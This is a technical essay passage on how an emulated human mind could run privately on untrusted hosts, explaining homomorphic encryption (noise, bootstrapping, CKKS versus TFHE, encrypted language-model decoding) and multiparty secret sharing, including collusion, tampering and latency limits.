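Multiplying an encrypted number by a number the host can read is easy. To triple the encrypted 2, the host triples both halves of (123, 62) and gets (369, 186), which decrypts to 603, which represents 6. The noise also triples, from 1 to 3.

Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work. Before rounding, the ciphertexts for 2 and 3 decrypt to 201 and 298. Their product is 59,898, close to the 60,000 that represents 6 at a scale of 100 × 100. Most of the difference comes from each message multiplying the other's error. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes a similar scheme in which multiplication adds the lengths of the noises, so two ciphertexts with 10 bits of noise each produce one with about 20 bits. Squaring the result gives 40 bits, and squaring again gives 80. Adding two ciphertexts lengthens the noise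 by about one bit at most.

The product also contains the square of the secret key, because each ciphertext contributes one factor of the key. The host therefore has three numbers instead of the usual two. It can convert them back into a normal pair with one of the evaluation keys, an encryption of the secret key's square.

A modulus of 1000 is too small to hold 59,898, so a cipher that supports multiplication needs a larger one. With a modulus of 1,000,000, the host could divide the product by 100 to restore the original scale. But this also divides the modulus by 100, leaving 10,000, which is too small for a second multiplication of the same kind. CKKS works in much the same way, starting with a very large modulus that shrinks with each multiplication. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications it can still undergo in a row. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language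 Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses settings that allow 13 multiplications in a row before the host has to refresh the ciphertext.

A mind's state would use up 13 levels almost at once, since each step starts from the result of the last.

### Refreshing a ciphertext without reading it

Decryption removes noise because its last step is rounding. A host with the secret key could therefore decrypt a ciphertext that has become too noisy and encrypt it again, but it would see the message. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (Gentry, 2009) introduced a way to do this without revealing the message to the host. The user gives the host an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the host uses it to run the decryption program under encryption.

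In the small cipher, the host already holds the two halves of the worn-out ciphertext. Using a version of the cipher with a larger modulus, it could take an encryption of 7, multiply it by the first half, subtract the result from the second half and round to the nearest hundred. Every intermediate value would stay encrypted. The rounding would remove the old noise, so the new ciphertext would contain only the noise added by the refresh. This process, called bootstrapping, makes unlimited computation possible if the decryption program is short enough for the scheme to run it and still have room for at least one more operation. Gentry's first design could not quite do this, so he changed it to do part of the decryption in advance.

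Gentry compares the process to a jeweller's workers assembling rings inside locked gloveboxes with gloves that stiffen after a minute. When the gloves stiffen, the worker puts the box inside a second one that contains the first box's key. The worker then uses the second box's gloves to unlock the first box and continue the assembly.

In the analogy, if every box needs a different key, the jeweller must decide in advance how many boxes to supply. Similarly, a host with a fixed chain of encrypted keys could run a mind only until the chain ended, unless somebody supplied more keys. Gentry's solution is to encrypt the secret key under itself, so that the host can use the same encrypted key for every refresh. This removes the limit, but it requires a further assumption, called circular security, that publishing a key encrypted under itself does not help an attacker.

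### Approximate numbers or exact bits

Unlike the small cipher, CKKS leaves no gap between the message and the noise, so the noise alters the last digits of the number, much like rounding error on an ordinary computer. In return, one ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers, and a single operation acts on all of them at once.

CKKS bootstrapping also runs decryption under encryption, but it cannot round the noise away because it cannot distinguish the noise from the number's last digits. It restores the ciphertext's levels but not its accuracy. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that each bootstrap adds some approximation error.

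TFHE is the best-known alternative. It encrypts single bits or small whole numbers. Its refresh step, bootstrapping, returns each one to an exact value and can also compute any function by looking up the answer in a small encrypted table. But TFHE processes few values at a time, which makes the huge matrix multiplications in modern neural networks very slow.

CKKS suits artificial networks that multiply large matrices, apply smooth functions and tolerate small errors. TFHE suits neurons that fire when their voltage crosses a threshold, because each neuron must make an exact yes-or-no decision. CKKS can only add and multiply, so it must approximate that decision with a polynomial. Fan and colleagues give a standard bound in which the polynomial's degree, its highest power, grows in proportion to the range of values it must cover. The degree also rises as the permitted error shrinks, and rises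 faster for less smooth functions.

A threshold is the worst case because a polynomial cannot jump. If a neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1, any polynomial approximation must be wrong by at least half a unit somewhere near the jump, so at some voltages a CKKS neuron would emit half a spike. A steeper polynomial would narrow this range of voltages but need more multiplications.

An emulated brain might use both schemes, with CKKS adding up the signals that reach each neuron and TFHE computing whether it fires. Kanpak and Unat describe ROSETTA, a language-model system that already divides its work this way. It uses TFHE tables for nonlinear functions, and a cost model assigns each operation to one scheme or the other.

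### Closing the loop

Most encrypted language models need the user's help to generate each token. The server computes encrypted scores for every possible next token and sends them to the user, who decrypts them, chooses a token, encrypts it and sends it back. A mind running on a hostile host may have nobody outside to do this, and certainly nobody who could do it every millisecond.

Kanpak and Unat's system, AR-HE, keeps the whole loop on the server. They published it in October 2026 and describe it as the first to do so under CKKS on graphics processors. The user sends one encrypted prompt and can then go offline until the reply is finished. For each token, the server does the following:

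1. It runs the language model on the encrypted text so far and computes an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It turns the scores into an encrypted list that has a 1 at the winning token and 0 everywhere else.
3. It multiplies this list by the model's table of token representations, which leaves the winning token's representation, still encrypted.
4. It writes that representation into the encrypted state and starts again.

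The server computes the mind's next state, S[t+1], from its current state, S[t], and feeds the result back in, without anyone decrypting either. Kanpak and Unat ran this loop on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using one Nvidia H100 processor. Each token took 544 seconds, down from 4,715 seconds before they optimised the system.

Most of the time saved came from bootstrapping less often, because one bootstrap took about a third of a second, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication. The unoptimised system needed 11,751 bootstraps to generate a token. Kanpak and Unat cut this to 10,023 by skipping calculations that could not affect the output, then to 2,535 by packing several values into one ciphertext before refreshing them. Finally, they stored encrypted intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, which cut the number to 1,072.

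The feedback itself added little running time. If the user chose each token, the server would save only 2.2% of its time, while the user would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to receive 16 tokens. This is encouraging for a digital mind, because it suggests that the thinking within each step takes most of the time and that going on to the next step without outside help adds little. But GPT-2 small is far simpler than any plausible mind, and AR-HE ran it with random weights, since the running time doesn't depend on what the model has learned. The experiment tested whether the encrypted loop produced the same tokens as a plaintext one and did not measure the quality of the text.

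### Both sides of every decision

An ordinary program saves work by following only one branch of a decision. A host running an encrypted program cannot, because it must not learn which branch the program took. It has to calculate both possible results, x and y, and combine them with an encrypted bit c that is either 1 or 0:

result = c × x + (1 − c) × y

If c is 1, the second term is zero and the result is x. If c is 0, the result is y. The host does the same work in both cases.

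A host searching someone's encrypted files also has to process all of them. Gentry points out that if it skipped half, it would learn that those files were irrelevant. AR-HE likewise multiplies its encrypted list by the whole table of tokens to retrieve a single token.

If an encrypted mind recalled one childhood memory, the host would have to process every location where that memory might be stored. Many simulations of spiking neurons save time by updating only the neurons that have just received a signal. An encrypted simulation would have to update the others as well, so a person in dreamless sleep would need as much computing as one solving a hard problem.

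The mind could give up some privacy to reduce the host's work. In Gentry's example, a user who reveals that the files they want are in a particular 1% of their data can cut that work by a factor of 100. A mind could similarly tell the host which brain regions were active, but a record of that over many years might reveal a lot about the person.

The host also can't tell when to stop. In AR-HE, the server can't detect when the model has finished its reply, so the user sets the number of tokens in advance and discards any that come after the end. In Christiano's home, the occupant can pause whenever they like, but under FHE alone, the host couldn't read a mind's request to pause and would keep going. Something with access to the key, such as Christiano's obfuscated controller, would have to decrypt that one request.

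### When a value leaves its expected range

CKKS also requires polynomial approximations of many smooth functions in a neural network. AR-HE replaces GELU, a function the network applies to each artificial neuron's signal, with a polynomial of degree 47. Such a polynomial closely matches GELU within the range it was fitted to, but outside that range its values can become enormous.

Division has a similar weakness. AR-HE computes reciprocals by a method that repeatedly replaces a number D with D × (2 − D). Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.75, then about 0.94, and approaches 1. Starting from 2.5, it gives −1.25, then about −4.1, then about −25, moving further from 1 at each step.

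Designers choose the ranges by running the model on sample text in plaintext. Fan and colleagues compared two large collections of text and found that typical values were about the same size for both, although they differed in some parts of the model. They warn that future inputs could still produce values outside the ranges, so they add safety margins.

Large language models make the problem worse because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. Every polynomial must cover a wider range to include these outliers, so it needs a higher degree. Park and colleagues reduce the outliers by adding meaningless tokens to the start of the input and by rotating the model's internal coordinates, which spreads each extreme value over many smaller ones. They adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate for the rotation, so the model's answers don't change.

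Calibrating a mind would be harder. Before encrypting it, someone would have to record its activity in plaintext, in a wide enough range of situations to find its extremes. Recordings of ordinary days would not show what happens during terror, a seizure or an experience no human brain has had. A margin too narrow for these states could fail when one occurred, but a margin wide enough for all of them would slow the mind down all the time.

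### Errors that last for years

Even when every value stays within range, CKKS makes small errors. Math ∩ Programming reports that one pass through a three-layer fraud detector, without any bootstrapping, lost about 2 bits of precision compared with the plaintext version. Settings that preserve more precision make the program slower.

A language model can tolerate many such errors because it outputs the token with the highest score, and a small error rarely changes which token that is. AR-HE usually chose the same tokens as the plaintext model. Kanpak and Unat generated two tokens from prompts of every length from 40 to 52 tokens on the small test model nanoGPT, and only the 48-token prompt produced a wrong token. In longer runs, one prompt produced 24 correct tokens out of 24, another 16 out of 16, and a third only 5 out of 8.

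They traced a similar failure, under slightly different settings, to one bootstrap whose error was 32 times as large as at the same point in a successful run. The next operation took the reciprocal of a small number, and the error was large enough to ruin the result. Average accuracy was a poor predictor of such failures. One step produced the wrong token even though its final internal values matched the plaintext ones almost perfectly (0.9997, where 1 is exact agreement), while another produced the right token with a score of only 0.754.

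Kanpak and Unat decrypted every intermediate value in the failed step to find the fault. Diagnosing an encrypted mind this way would mean reading its thoughts. A chatbot's user can notice a strange word and start again, but a mind's error would become part of the state that all its later thoughts started from.

A slow buildup of error may be more worrying than sudden failure. Kanpak and Unat repeatedly added new values to a stored ciphertext and found that the error grew faster than independent errors would. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows as the number of additions to the power of 0.5, but the measured power was 0.814. After 64 additions, the error was still about ten thousand times smaller than the system could tolerate. If it kept growing at the measured rate, it would reach the limit after about 5 million additions. At one addition per millisecond, that would take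 around an hour and a half, whereas independent errors would take more than two months.

This calculation goes far beyond what Kanpak and Unat measured, and a mind's state wouldn't behave exactly like their stored ciphertext. Brains are noisy, and errors in momentary activity may fade as new signals arrive. Errors in long-term connection strengths are more serious because nothing restores the original values. A designer could store those strengths as exact whole numbers and round every change before adding it. This would stop the drift but require many more of the exact decisions that CKKS handles badly.

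### Encrypting what the mind has learned

In AR-HE and the systems of Fan and colleagues and of Park and colleagues, as in Bel-0, the server holds the model's weights in plaintext, an advantage that a protected mind would not have. A mind's connection strengths contain its memories and values, so they would have to be encrypted too. Only the general rules of the program C, such as the equations for how neurons respond to signals, could safely be public.

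Encrypting the weights changes the most common operation in the network. The host would have to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, instead of multiplying encrypted signals by numbers it can read, as in the easy tripling of 2. Park and colleagues report that this takes much more computation for matrices, and they designed their system to do as little of it as possible. The technique exists, since language models already use it to compare tokens with one another, but a mind with encrypted weights would need it almost everywhere.

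Storage would grow too. With AR-HE's settings, a newly refreshed ciphertext takes up about 10.6 megabytes and holds 16,384 numbers. That is about 650 bytes per number, compared with the 2 bytes that plaintext models often use. A host could save space by storing weights at a lower level, but they would still be many times larger than in plaintext.

The wiring also needs to be hidden, because a host that can see which neurons connect to which has a detailed map of an individual brain, even without the connection strengths. Treating every pair of neurons as a possible connection would hide the map, but in a brain of 86 billion neurons it would mean handling about 7 × 10²¹ pairs, compared with perhaps 10¹⁴ real synapses. A better method would send the signals through a fixed network of encrypted switches, whose settings the host can't see. For 10¹⁴ signals, a standard design needs about 50 switches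 per connection.

A mind must also learn, so its connection strengths must change. A stored strength gathers no noise when the host only reads it, because noise grows only in the results of calculations. Learning replaces the stored strength with such a result, so noise builds up in it. In a simple model of a brain, a synapse's strength changes according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, so the host could multiply their two encrypted signals and add the product to the encrypted strength. It would have to do this for every synapse that might change, because skipping one would reveal that its neurons had been quiet.

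One result from AR-HE suggests that adding these changes need not take a prohibitive amount of computation. Kanpak and Unat added to a single stored ciphertext 384 times without bootstrapping it, because each addition had enough levels left. Forgetting could take more computation than learning. If a connection fades by a fixed fraction at each step, the host has to multiply its strength by a number slightly below 1, and each multiplication uses up a level. The host could save work by applying the fading in larger, less frequent steps, if the mind could tolerate the difference.

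Training an artificial network in the usual way would be harder than this simple kind of learning, because it computes the network's output and then works backwards through every layer to decide how each weight should change. This makes a longer chain of multiplications, which needs more bootstrapping.

### How well the security assumptions have held up

If someone found an efficient way to solve LWE, a host could read every encrypted mind it had stored. Regev gave a reason to doubt that anyone will. He proved that an efficient solution to LWE would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. The algorithm would work on even the hardest lattices, so typical cases of LWE can't be easy unless a quantum computer can also solve the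 hardest cases of these lattice problems efficiently.

The result depends on the assumption that quantum computers cannot solve those lattice problems. Regev acknowledged that the only evidence for this was that nobody had found a quantum algorithm that outperformed the classical ones. If forced to guess, he would say the assumption was true.

The learning with errors problem has withstood attack so far. *When the Learning With Errors Problem Meets the Coherent Ising Machine* (2026) reports that the leading classical attack is still an older method that searches for short steps in a lattice. Attacks based on machine learning need large amounts of training data and scale poorly to the sizes that cryptographers use. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey, notes that efficient quantum algorithms exist for attackers who can obtain the equations in a special quantum form. A host has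 only ordinary ciphertexts. The survey lists an efficient quantum attack on those as an open problem and describes one as highly unlikely.

The most serious scare came on 10 April 2024, when Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claimed an efficient quantum solution to LWE for certain settings. LWE underlies FHE and most of the new encryption standards that NIST, the US government's standards institute, had selected to resist quantum computers (Smart, 2024, *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*). On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step of Chen's algorithm. Chen did not know how to fix it, according to *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* (Cryptography Engineering, 2024).

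*Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* (Zhang, 2025) offers a replacement for the faulty part of Chen's method, but it works only under several additional conditions. One is that the earlier part of the algorithm supplies a piece of information that Zhang assumes is available. In August 2026, a paper by Daniel R. Simon, known for an early quantum algorithm, caused new concern. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, soon added that the paper seemed to contain critical errors and that its algorithm did not run efficiently.

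These failures are mildly reassuring, since capable people attacked the problem and did not break it. But for eight days in 2024, specialists could not rule out that much of lattice cryptography was broken. Schneier (2024) wrote in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* that the claim did not surprise him and that he thought cryptographers had not analysed lattice systems enough to be confident in them. LWE is about two decades old, and a mind might need it to stay secure for centuries.

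FHE also needs a much larger modulus relative to the noise than ordinary lattice-based encryption does, to leave room for multiplications. This makes LWE easier to attack unless the designers also lengthen the key. Kanpak and Unat chose their key length so that the fastest attack found by a standard estimating tool would take about 2^141 operations, well beyond any existing computer. They claim this security only against classical computers.

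Their proof also depends on circular security, as does every FHE system that bootstraps with a key encrypted under itself. Gentry knew of no attack on most schemes that use such a key, but he said circular security is typically hard to prove. Kanpak and Unat say nobody has shown that it follows from the structured version of LWE on which CKKS relies. An attack might therefore break bootstrapping without breaking LWE. A mind could avoid that risk by using a chain of different keys, but it would then depend on whoever supplies the next ones.

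If an encryption scheme began to look weak, a host could move a mind to a stronger scheme without decrypting the mind. Gentry's refresh turns a ciphertext under one key into a ciphertext under another, and the same method can change the scheme if the new scheme can run the old scheme's decryption program. The move would protect only what the mind thought and learned afterwards, because the host could keep the old ciphertexts.

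## How several hosts could run a mind that none of them can read

An old FHE ciphertext stays secret only while nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind it. Secret sharing can store a mind's state without that risk, because each host holds numbers that would look random even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. But the state then stays secret only if the hosts never combine their numbers.

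### Splitting a number between two hosts

Suppose a mind's state contains the number 6, and two hosts do all their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Whoever prepares the mind picks a random number, say 58, for Host A and gives Host B 49. The two shares add up to 107, which leaves a remainder of 6. Neither host can recover the 6 from its own share. Given Host B's 49, each possible secret from 0 to 100 would require a different value of Host A's share, and all those values are equally likely.

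Cryptographers call this additive secret sharing, and it lets the hosts add numbers without sending each other anything. If the state also contains a 7, split into 91 and 17, each host adds its own two shares. Host A gets 149, which leaves 48 after subtracting 101, and Host B gets 66. Those add up to 114, which leaves 13, the sum of 6 and 7.

Multiplying the two secrets is harder. Their product is (58 + 49) × (91 + 17), and two of its four terms, 58 × 17 and 49 × 91, need a number from each host. Hosts usually handle this with a Beaver triple, named after Donald Beaver, who published the method in 1991. A triple consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. The hosts receive shares of all three before the calculation starts. If a is 20 and b is 30, their product is 600, which leaves a remainder of 95, so c is 95.

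| Number | Value | Host A's share | Host B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 58 | 49 |
| y | 7 | 91 | 17 |
| a | 20 | 73 | 48 |
| b | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| c | 95 | 40 | 55 |

To multiply x by y, the hosts do the following:

1. Each host subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. Host A gets 86 and 79, and Host B gets 1 and 100.
2. They send each other these results and add them up. Both now know that x − a = 87 and y − b = 78.
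3. Each host uses its own shares to compute c + 87b + 78a, and Host A also adds 87 × 78. Host A ends up with 30 and Host B with 12.

The new shares add up to 42, which is 6 × 7. Together, the hosts have computed 95 + 87·30 + 78·20 + 87·78 = 11,051, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 101. The formula works because, modulo 101, x is a + 87 and y is b + 78, so their product is ab + 87b + 78a + 87·78.

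Revealing 87 is safe because a was random, so 87 could have come from any x. But the hosts need a fresh triple for every multiplication. If they used the same a to hide a second number, the difference between the two revealed values would equal the difference between the two secrets. A trusted dealer can supply the triples, or the hosts can make them together with slower cryptography. A dealer who remembers that a was 20 and learns the 87 from either host can add them and get x, which is 6, so the dealer must not collude with either host.

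Secret sharing avoids several of the difficulties of running a mind under FHE. Shares gather no noise, so they need no bootstrapping. A share is also about as large as the number it hides, whereas an FHE ciphertext is hundreds of times larger. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) starts and finishes every layer of a language model with fresh-looking shares, so it can chain any number of layers. It also secret-shares the model's weights along with the user's text. The same method could protect a mind's connection strengths as well as its passing thoughts.

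The hosts can also decide exactly whether a neuron's voltage has crossed its threshold, though this takes more messages than a multiplication. One way is to convert the shares into shares of individual bits and compare those. Another is function secret sharing, in which the hosts reveal the voltage plus a random mask and each applies a one-time key to the sum. The keys contain the threshold, shifted by the same mask, and the two results add up to 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't. Function secret sharing saves messages during the calculation, but someone must make and deliver very large keys beforehand (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026, *Beyond Latency*).

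### What happens when a host cheats

Many MPC systems assume that every host is honest but curious, meaning that it runs the agreed program but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A host that wants to hurt a mind has no reason to follow the program. MPC protocols fall into a few families, which differ in how they handle a host that deviates from it.

Garbled circuits, a technique from the 1980s, suit two hosts. The hosts write one step of the mind as a network of logic gates. Host A picks two random labels for each wire, one meaning 0 and the other 1, and encrypts every gate so that a pair of input labels unlocks only the correct output label. Host B collects one label for each input, by a method that hides its choices from Host A, and works through the circuit without knowing what the labels mean. In the basic version, Host A could garble a different program without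 Host B noticing. Stronger versions guard against this by making Host A prepare extra circuits and open some for inspection, or by attaching checks to the labels.

The hosts need only a few rounds of messages for each garbled circuit, however long the calculation is, but they have to send much more data. With common methods, Host A sends roughly 32 bytes for each gate that requires communication, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about a thousand such gates, or 32 kilobytes. With a Beaver triple, each host sends 8 bytes for the same multiplication. Host A also has to garble a new circuit for every step in running the mind.

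Honest-majority protocols use at least three hosts and assume that most of them are honest. Dong and colleagues' system splits each number into three pieces and gives each host two of them. For example, 6 could be split into 58, 20 and 29, which add up to 6 modulo 101. One host holds 58 and 20, another 20 and 29, and the last 29 and 58. Multiplying two numbers produces nine small products, and each host can compute three of them from the pieces it has. Each host adds up its three products, adds a random mask and sends the result to a neighbour, without needing triples. A single host learns nothing from its pieces, but any two hosts together hold all three pieces and can read everything.

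Dong and colleagues assume that all three hosts follow the rules. Other honest-majority protocols detect cheating, and some can finish the calculation without the cheating host. Cryptographers proved in the 1980s that a protocol can guarantee to finish despite cheating if a majority of hosts are honest and the hosts have a reliable way to broadcast messages. They also proved that no protocol can guarantee this for every calculation without an honest majority, as when one of two hosts stops replying.

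SPDZ-style protocols protect a mind's secrets and catch tampering even if only one host is honest. They attach an authentication code to every shared number. The code is the number multiplied by a secret key, and both the code and the key exist only as shares. If the key is 33, the code for 6 is 198, which leaves 97 after subtracting 101. A host that secretly adds 1 to its share changes the 6 to a 7, whose code should be 29. To hide the change, it would also have to add 33 to its share of the code, but it doesn't know the key. A guess would have a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, use much larger numbers and three codes for each value. They calculate that forgery would succeed with a probability of about 2^−148 over billions of checks.

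When a check fails, the honest hosts abort, meaning they stop and discard the result. This is good enough for a bank's calculation, because the bank can start again with different partners. But when the hosts are running a mind, any one of them can stop the mind whenever it likes. Xue and colleagues state that their design doesn't prevent this, and that a cheating host may see its own output before deciding whether the others get theirs. Some protocols also fail to identify the cheating host, so it could keep sabotaging new attempts and blaming its partners.

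Checking that hosts follow the rules also slows the computation. Xue and colleagues compare a system that trusts its hosts with one that checks them, both running BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. With checking, the one-time material rises from 17.1 to 37.6 gigabytes per query, and the time on a local network rises from 18.8 to 43.9 seconds. They estimate by modelling that their own design would take about 4 seconds. But it puts a protected hardware module in each server and lets that module see the data, so a mind would again have to trust a chip its host holds.

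Secret sharing involves a tradeoff between privacy and survival, because any group of hosts that can keep the mind running after the others have gone must hold enough shares to read it. If a mind is split additively among ten hosts, it stays secret unless all ten collude, but any one of them can destroy it by deleting its shares. If any two of three hosts can keep the mind running, it survives the loss of one host, but any two can read it.

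### Waiting for messages

Park and colleagues, who build FHE systems, give two major drawbacks of MPC. The parties have to exchange many rounds of messages, and they must not collude. In each round, the hosts have to finish an exchange before they can continue the calculation, as in the second step of the multiplication above.

Suppose each step of an emulated brain simulates 1 millisecond of brain activity and needs 50 rounds of communication between the hosts, one after another. If each round trip takes 1 millisecond, the step takes 50 milliseconds and the mind runs 50 times slower than real time. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the mind runs 2,500 times slower, and one day of experience takes nearly seven years. These figures leave out the time for the arithmetic.

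Faster processors wouldn't help, because the delay depends mostly on distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 1-millisecond round trip limits the hosts to 100 kilometres apart. *LRD-MPC* (2026) gives 35 milliseconds as the average delay between northern and southern cities in the United States. With that delay, the imaginary brain would run 1,750 times slower than real time. Huang and colleagues assume 70 milliseconds for distant hosts and 0.02 for hosts on the same local network. At 0.02 milliseconds, the 50 rounds would be fast enough for the brain to run in real time, but the hosts would have to be in the same building, where a single owner could probably gain access to them all.

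Fifty rounds may also be optimistic. The running times that *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) projects for BERT-base over different networks imply about 1,100 rounds for a single pass through the model's 12 layers. The pass took 1.1 seconds without a long-distance network between the hosts. With Huang and colleagues' 70-millisecond delay, the hosts would spend nearly 80 seconds waiting for each other.

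A larger brain requires the hosts to send more data, but not necessarily in more rounds, since they can process all its neurons at once and bundle the messages. In a three-host system like Dong and colleagues', each host can add up a neuron's incoming signals before sending anything, so it sends one number per neuron instead of one per synapse. For 86 billion neurons and 8-byte numbers, each host would send 688 gigabytes for every multiplication stage of every step. The fastest connection that Huang and colleagues consider carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the transfer would take about 14 seconds, or 14,000 times as long as the millisecond being simulated. Hiding the brain's wiring would add much more data. Hosts can buy extra lines to carry more data, but they can't buy a shorter delay in each round.

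Garbled circuits would largely remove the waiting, but the hosts would have to exchange far more data. A designer might therefore use them only for parts of the brain model that involve long chains of small decisions.

### Language models on secret shares

In 2023, Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, under MPC, which they believed was a first for a model of that size. They reported about five minutes per token, and the model chose the same tokens as the plaintext version. BumbleBee, a two-party system published in 2025 that needs no dealer, takes about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

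Graphics processors and function secret sharing have since made MPC much faster. Ma and colleagues ran 64 tokens through LLaMA-7B in 8.9 seconds. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines MPC with FHE to process much longer texts.

| System | What it ran | Time | Machines and network | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, one new token after 8 | 200 seconds | Three 128-thread cloud servers, 0.1 ms round trip | All three hosts follow the rules and no two collude |
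| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, one pass over 64 tokens | 8.9 seconds, plus 5.1 to make the keys | Two graphics processors, one per host, with no long-distance network | Both hosts follow the rules and collude neither with each other nor with the dealer |
| Zhu and colleagues | A 12-layer Mamba-2 model, one pass over 2,048 tokens | 77.3 minutes | One graphics processor (A100) | The client and server follow the rules and do not collude |

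The speed of Ma and colleagues' method depends on 134 gigabytes of one-time keys for each pass. A mind that ran these passes back to back for a day would use up 1.3 petabytes of keys, as much as the memory of an emulated human brain on the lower estimates. They also treated the model's weights as public in their experiment, although they say the method works with secret weights too.

Zhu and colleagues' model has a compact internal state that it updates with each new token, much as a mind's program turns S[t] into S[t+1]. They make this practical by combining the updates in pairs, then combining the pairs, so that 2,048 updates need only a short chain of dependent operations. This works because the whole text is available at the start and each update is a simple multiplication and addition. A mind's next input often depends on what it has just said or done, and updates to neurons with thresholds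 are harder to combine, so its hosts would usually have to compute the steps in order.

Bel-0 runs a model about the size of LLaMA-7B under FHE at about two tokens per second, using only one host, so MPC is no longer certain to be the faster technique. The review *From Models to Services* (2026) finds that most tests of cryptographic methods use models no larger than BERT, and that delays are still orders of magnitude longer than in plaintext. *Maverick* (2026), which sends a model's heaviest arithmetic to a stronger machine, leaves reducing the number of communication rounds for private use to future work.

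### Collusion

An authentication code can expose a host that tampers with a shared number, but not two hosts that pool their shares. Host A can send Host B a copy of its shares over an ordinary private line, and Host B can add them to its own while the protocol runs as before. Neither the mind nor an auditor who checked every message the protocol requires would notice.

The hosts can also save their shares of the mind's memories and combine them later. If Host A goes bankrupt in thirty years and Host B buys its old disks, Host B can add the saved shares together and read the mind as it was thirty years earlier.

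Two hosts with different names may have the same owner, or rent space from the same cloud company, which can read the memory of both. Huang and colleagues warn that non-collusion is hard to guarantee when all the servers are in one place or a single provider controls them, so they treat long-distance networks as the normal case. Most of the fastest published results, however, come from machines close together. Dong and colleagues ran all three of their hosts on Alibaba Cloud, which is reasonable for a speed test but in real use would let Alibaba read everything.

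A government can order every host in its territory to hand over its shares and forbid the hosts to tell anyone. A hacker may be able to break into several hosts at once if they run the same operating system. The number of hosts therefore matters less than the number of separate people or failures it would take to bring enough shares together.

*CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) describes a system that does without this assumption. It analyses DNA sequences with a 15-billion-parameter model, and the data stay private even if all the servers collude. A trusted client keeps the keys and 4% of the model, and sends the servers only encrypted numbers to multiply. Using a compressed version of the model, the system processed 1,024 tokens in 5 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for an unprotected run. But the client decrypts the results at every layer, the model's weights are public, and the system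 doesn't check for tampering. A mind run this way would need its own client outside the hosts' reach, and whoever controlled that client could read the mind's thoughts.

### Refreshing the shares

Hosts can make stolen shares useless by regularly replacing the shares they hold. Suppose Host A holds 58 and Host B holds 49, which together represent 6. They agree on a random number, 33. Host A adds it to get 91, and Host B subtracts it to get 16. The new shares still represent 6. But a thief who stole 58 from Host A last year and steals 16 from Host B today gets 74, which reveals nothing. Both hosts must delete the old shares and the 33, because anyone who later learned the 33 could work out the old shares from the new ones.

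Refreshing the shares can make a thief much less likely to collect a matching set. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing Host A's shares and an independent 1% chance of stealing Host B's. If the shares of a childhood memory never change, the thief has about a 40% chance of getting both sets within a century. If the hosts refresh them every year, the thief must steal both sets in the same year, and the chance over a century falls to about 1%.

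The mind's current activity gets new shares with each multiplication. The hosts need to deliberately refresh the shares of long-term memories and connection strengths, which may otherwise stay the same for decades. They can avoid sending each other petabytes by generating the random numbers for the refresh from a short seed that they both know.

Refreshing the shares protects a mind if thieves steal them from different hosts at different times. It doesn't protect the mind from hosts that keep old shares they should delete, and nobody can prove that a host has no hidden copy. It also doesn't help if one host has been dishonest for years and the other turns dishonest today, because they can pool their current shares, which together contain everything the mind still remembers.

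A similar method can move a mind to new hosts. Each old host splits each of its shares into random pieces and sends one piece to each new host, which adds up the pieces it receives to get its new share. A mind could use this to leave if it heard that two of its hosts were about to merge. The move would be safe only if enough of the old hosts then erased their shares.

### Sharing only the key

Threshold FHE combines the two techniques. One host runs the mind under FHE, and several parties hold shares of the secret key, so nobody can decrypt anything unless enough of them cooperate.

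Two keyholders can decrypt a message in the small cipher from the previous section, which has the key 7 and works modulo 1000, without either of them seeing the key. One holds the share 612 and the other holds 395, which add up to 1007, or 7 modulo 1000. The ciphertext (579, 552) encrypts 5, and decrypting it means subtracting 7 × 579 from 552. Each keyholder multiplies 579 by their own share, which gives 348 and 705 modulo 1000. Those add up to 1053, or 53 modulo 1000, and 552 − 53 is 499, which rounds to 500 and so represents 5.

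The keyholders can't safely announce 348 and 705, though, because anyone who knew the 579 could use those exact answers to work out their shares. Each keyholder therefore adds a small random error before announcing their answer. If they announce 350 and 704, the result is 498, which still rounds to 500.

This arrangement removes most of the waiting, because the keyholders exchange messages only when the mind wants to send something out. They can live on different continents without slowing its thoughts. In ordinary MPC, every host must do the whole computation on its own shares, and the computation runs only as fast as the slowest host, so a charity that wanted to protect a mind would need a data centre. Here a keyholder needs only a modest computer, so relatives or a small charity could take part.

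Threshold FHE also allows a mind to have several spare hosts without giving any of them the power to decrypt it. Any host with the encrypted state and the evaluation keys can continue the computation. Running the mind this way still incurs the full overhead of FHE.

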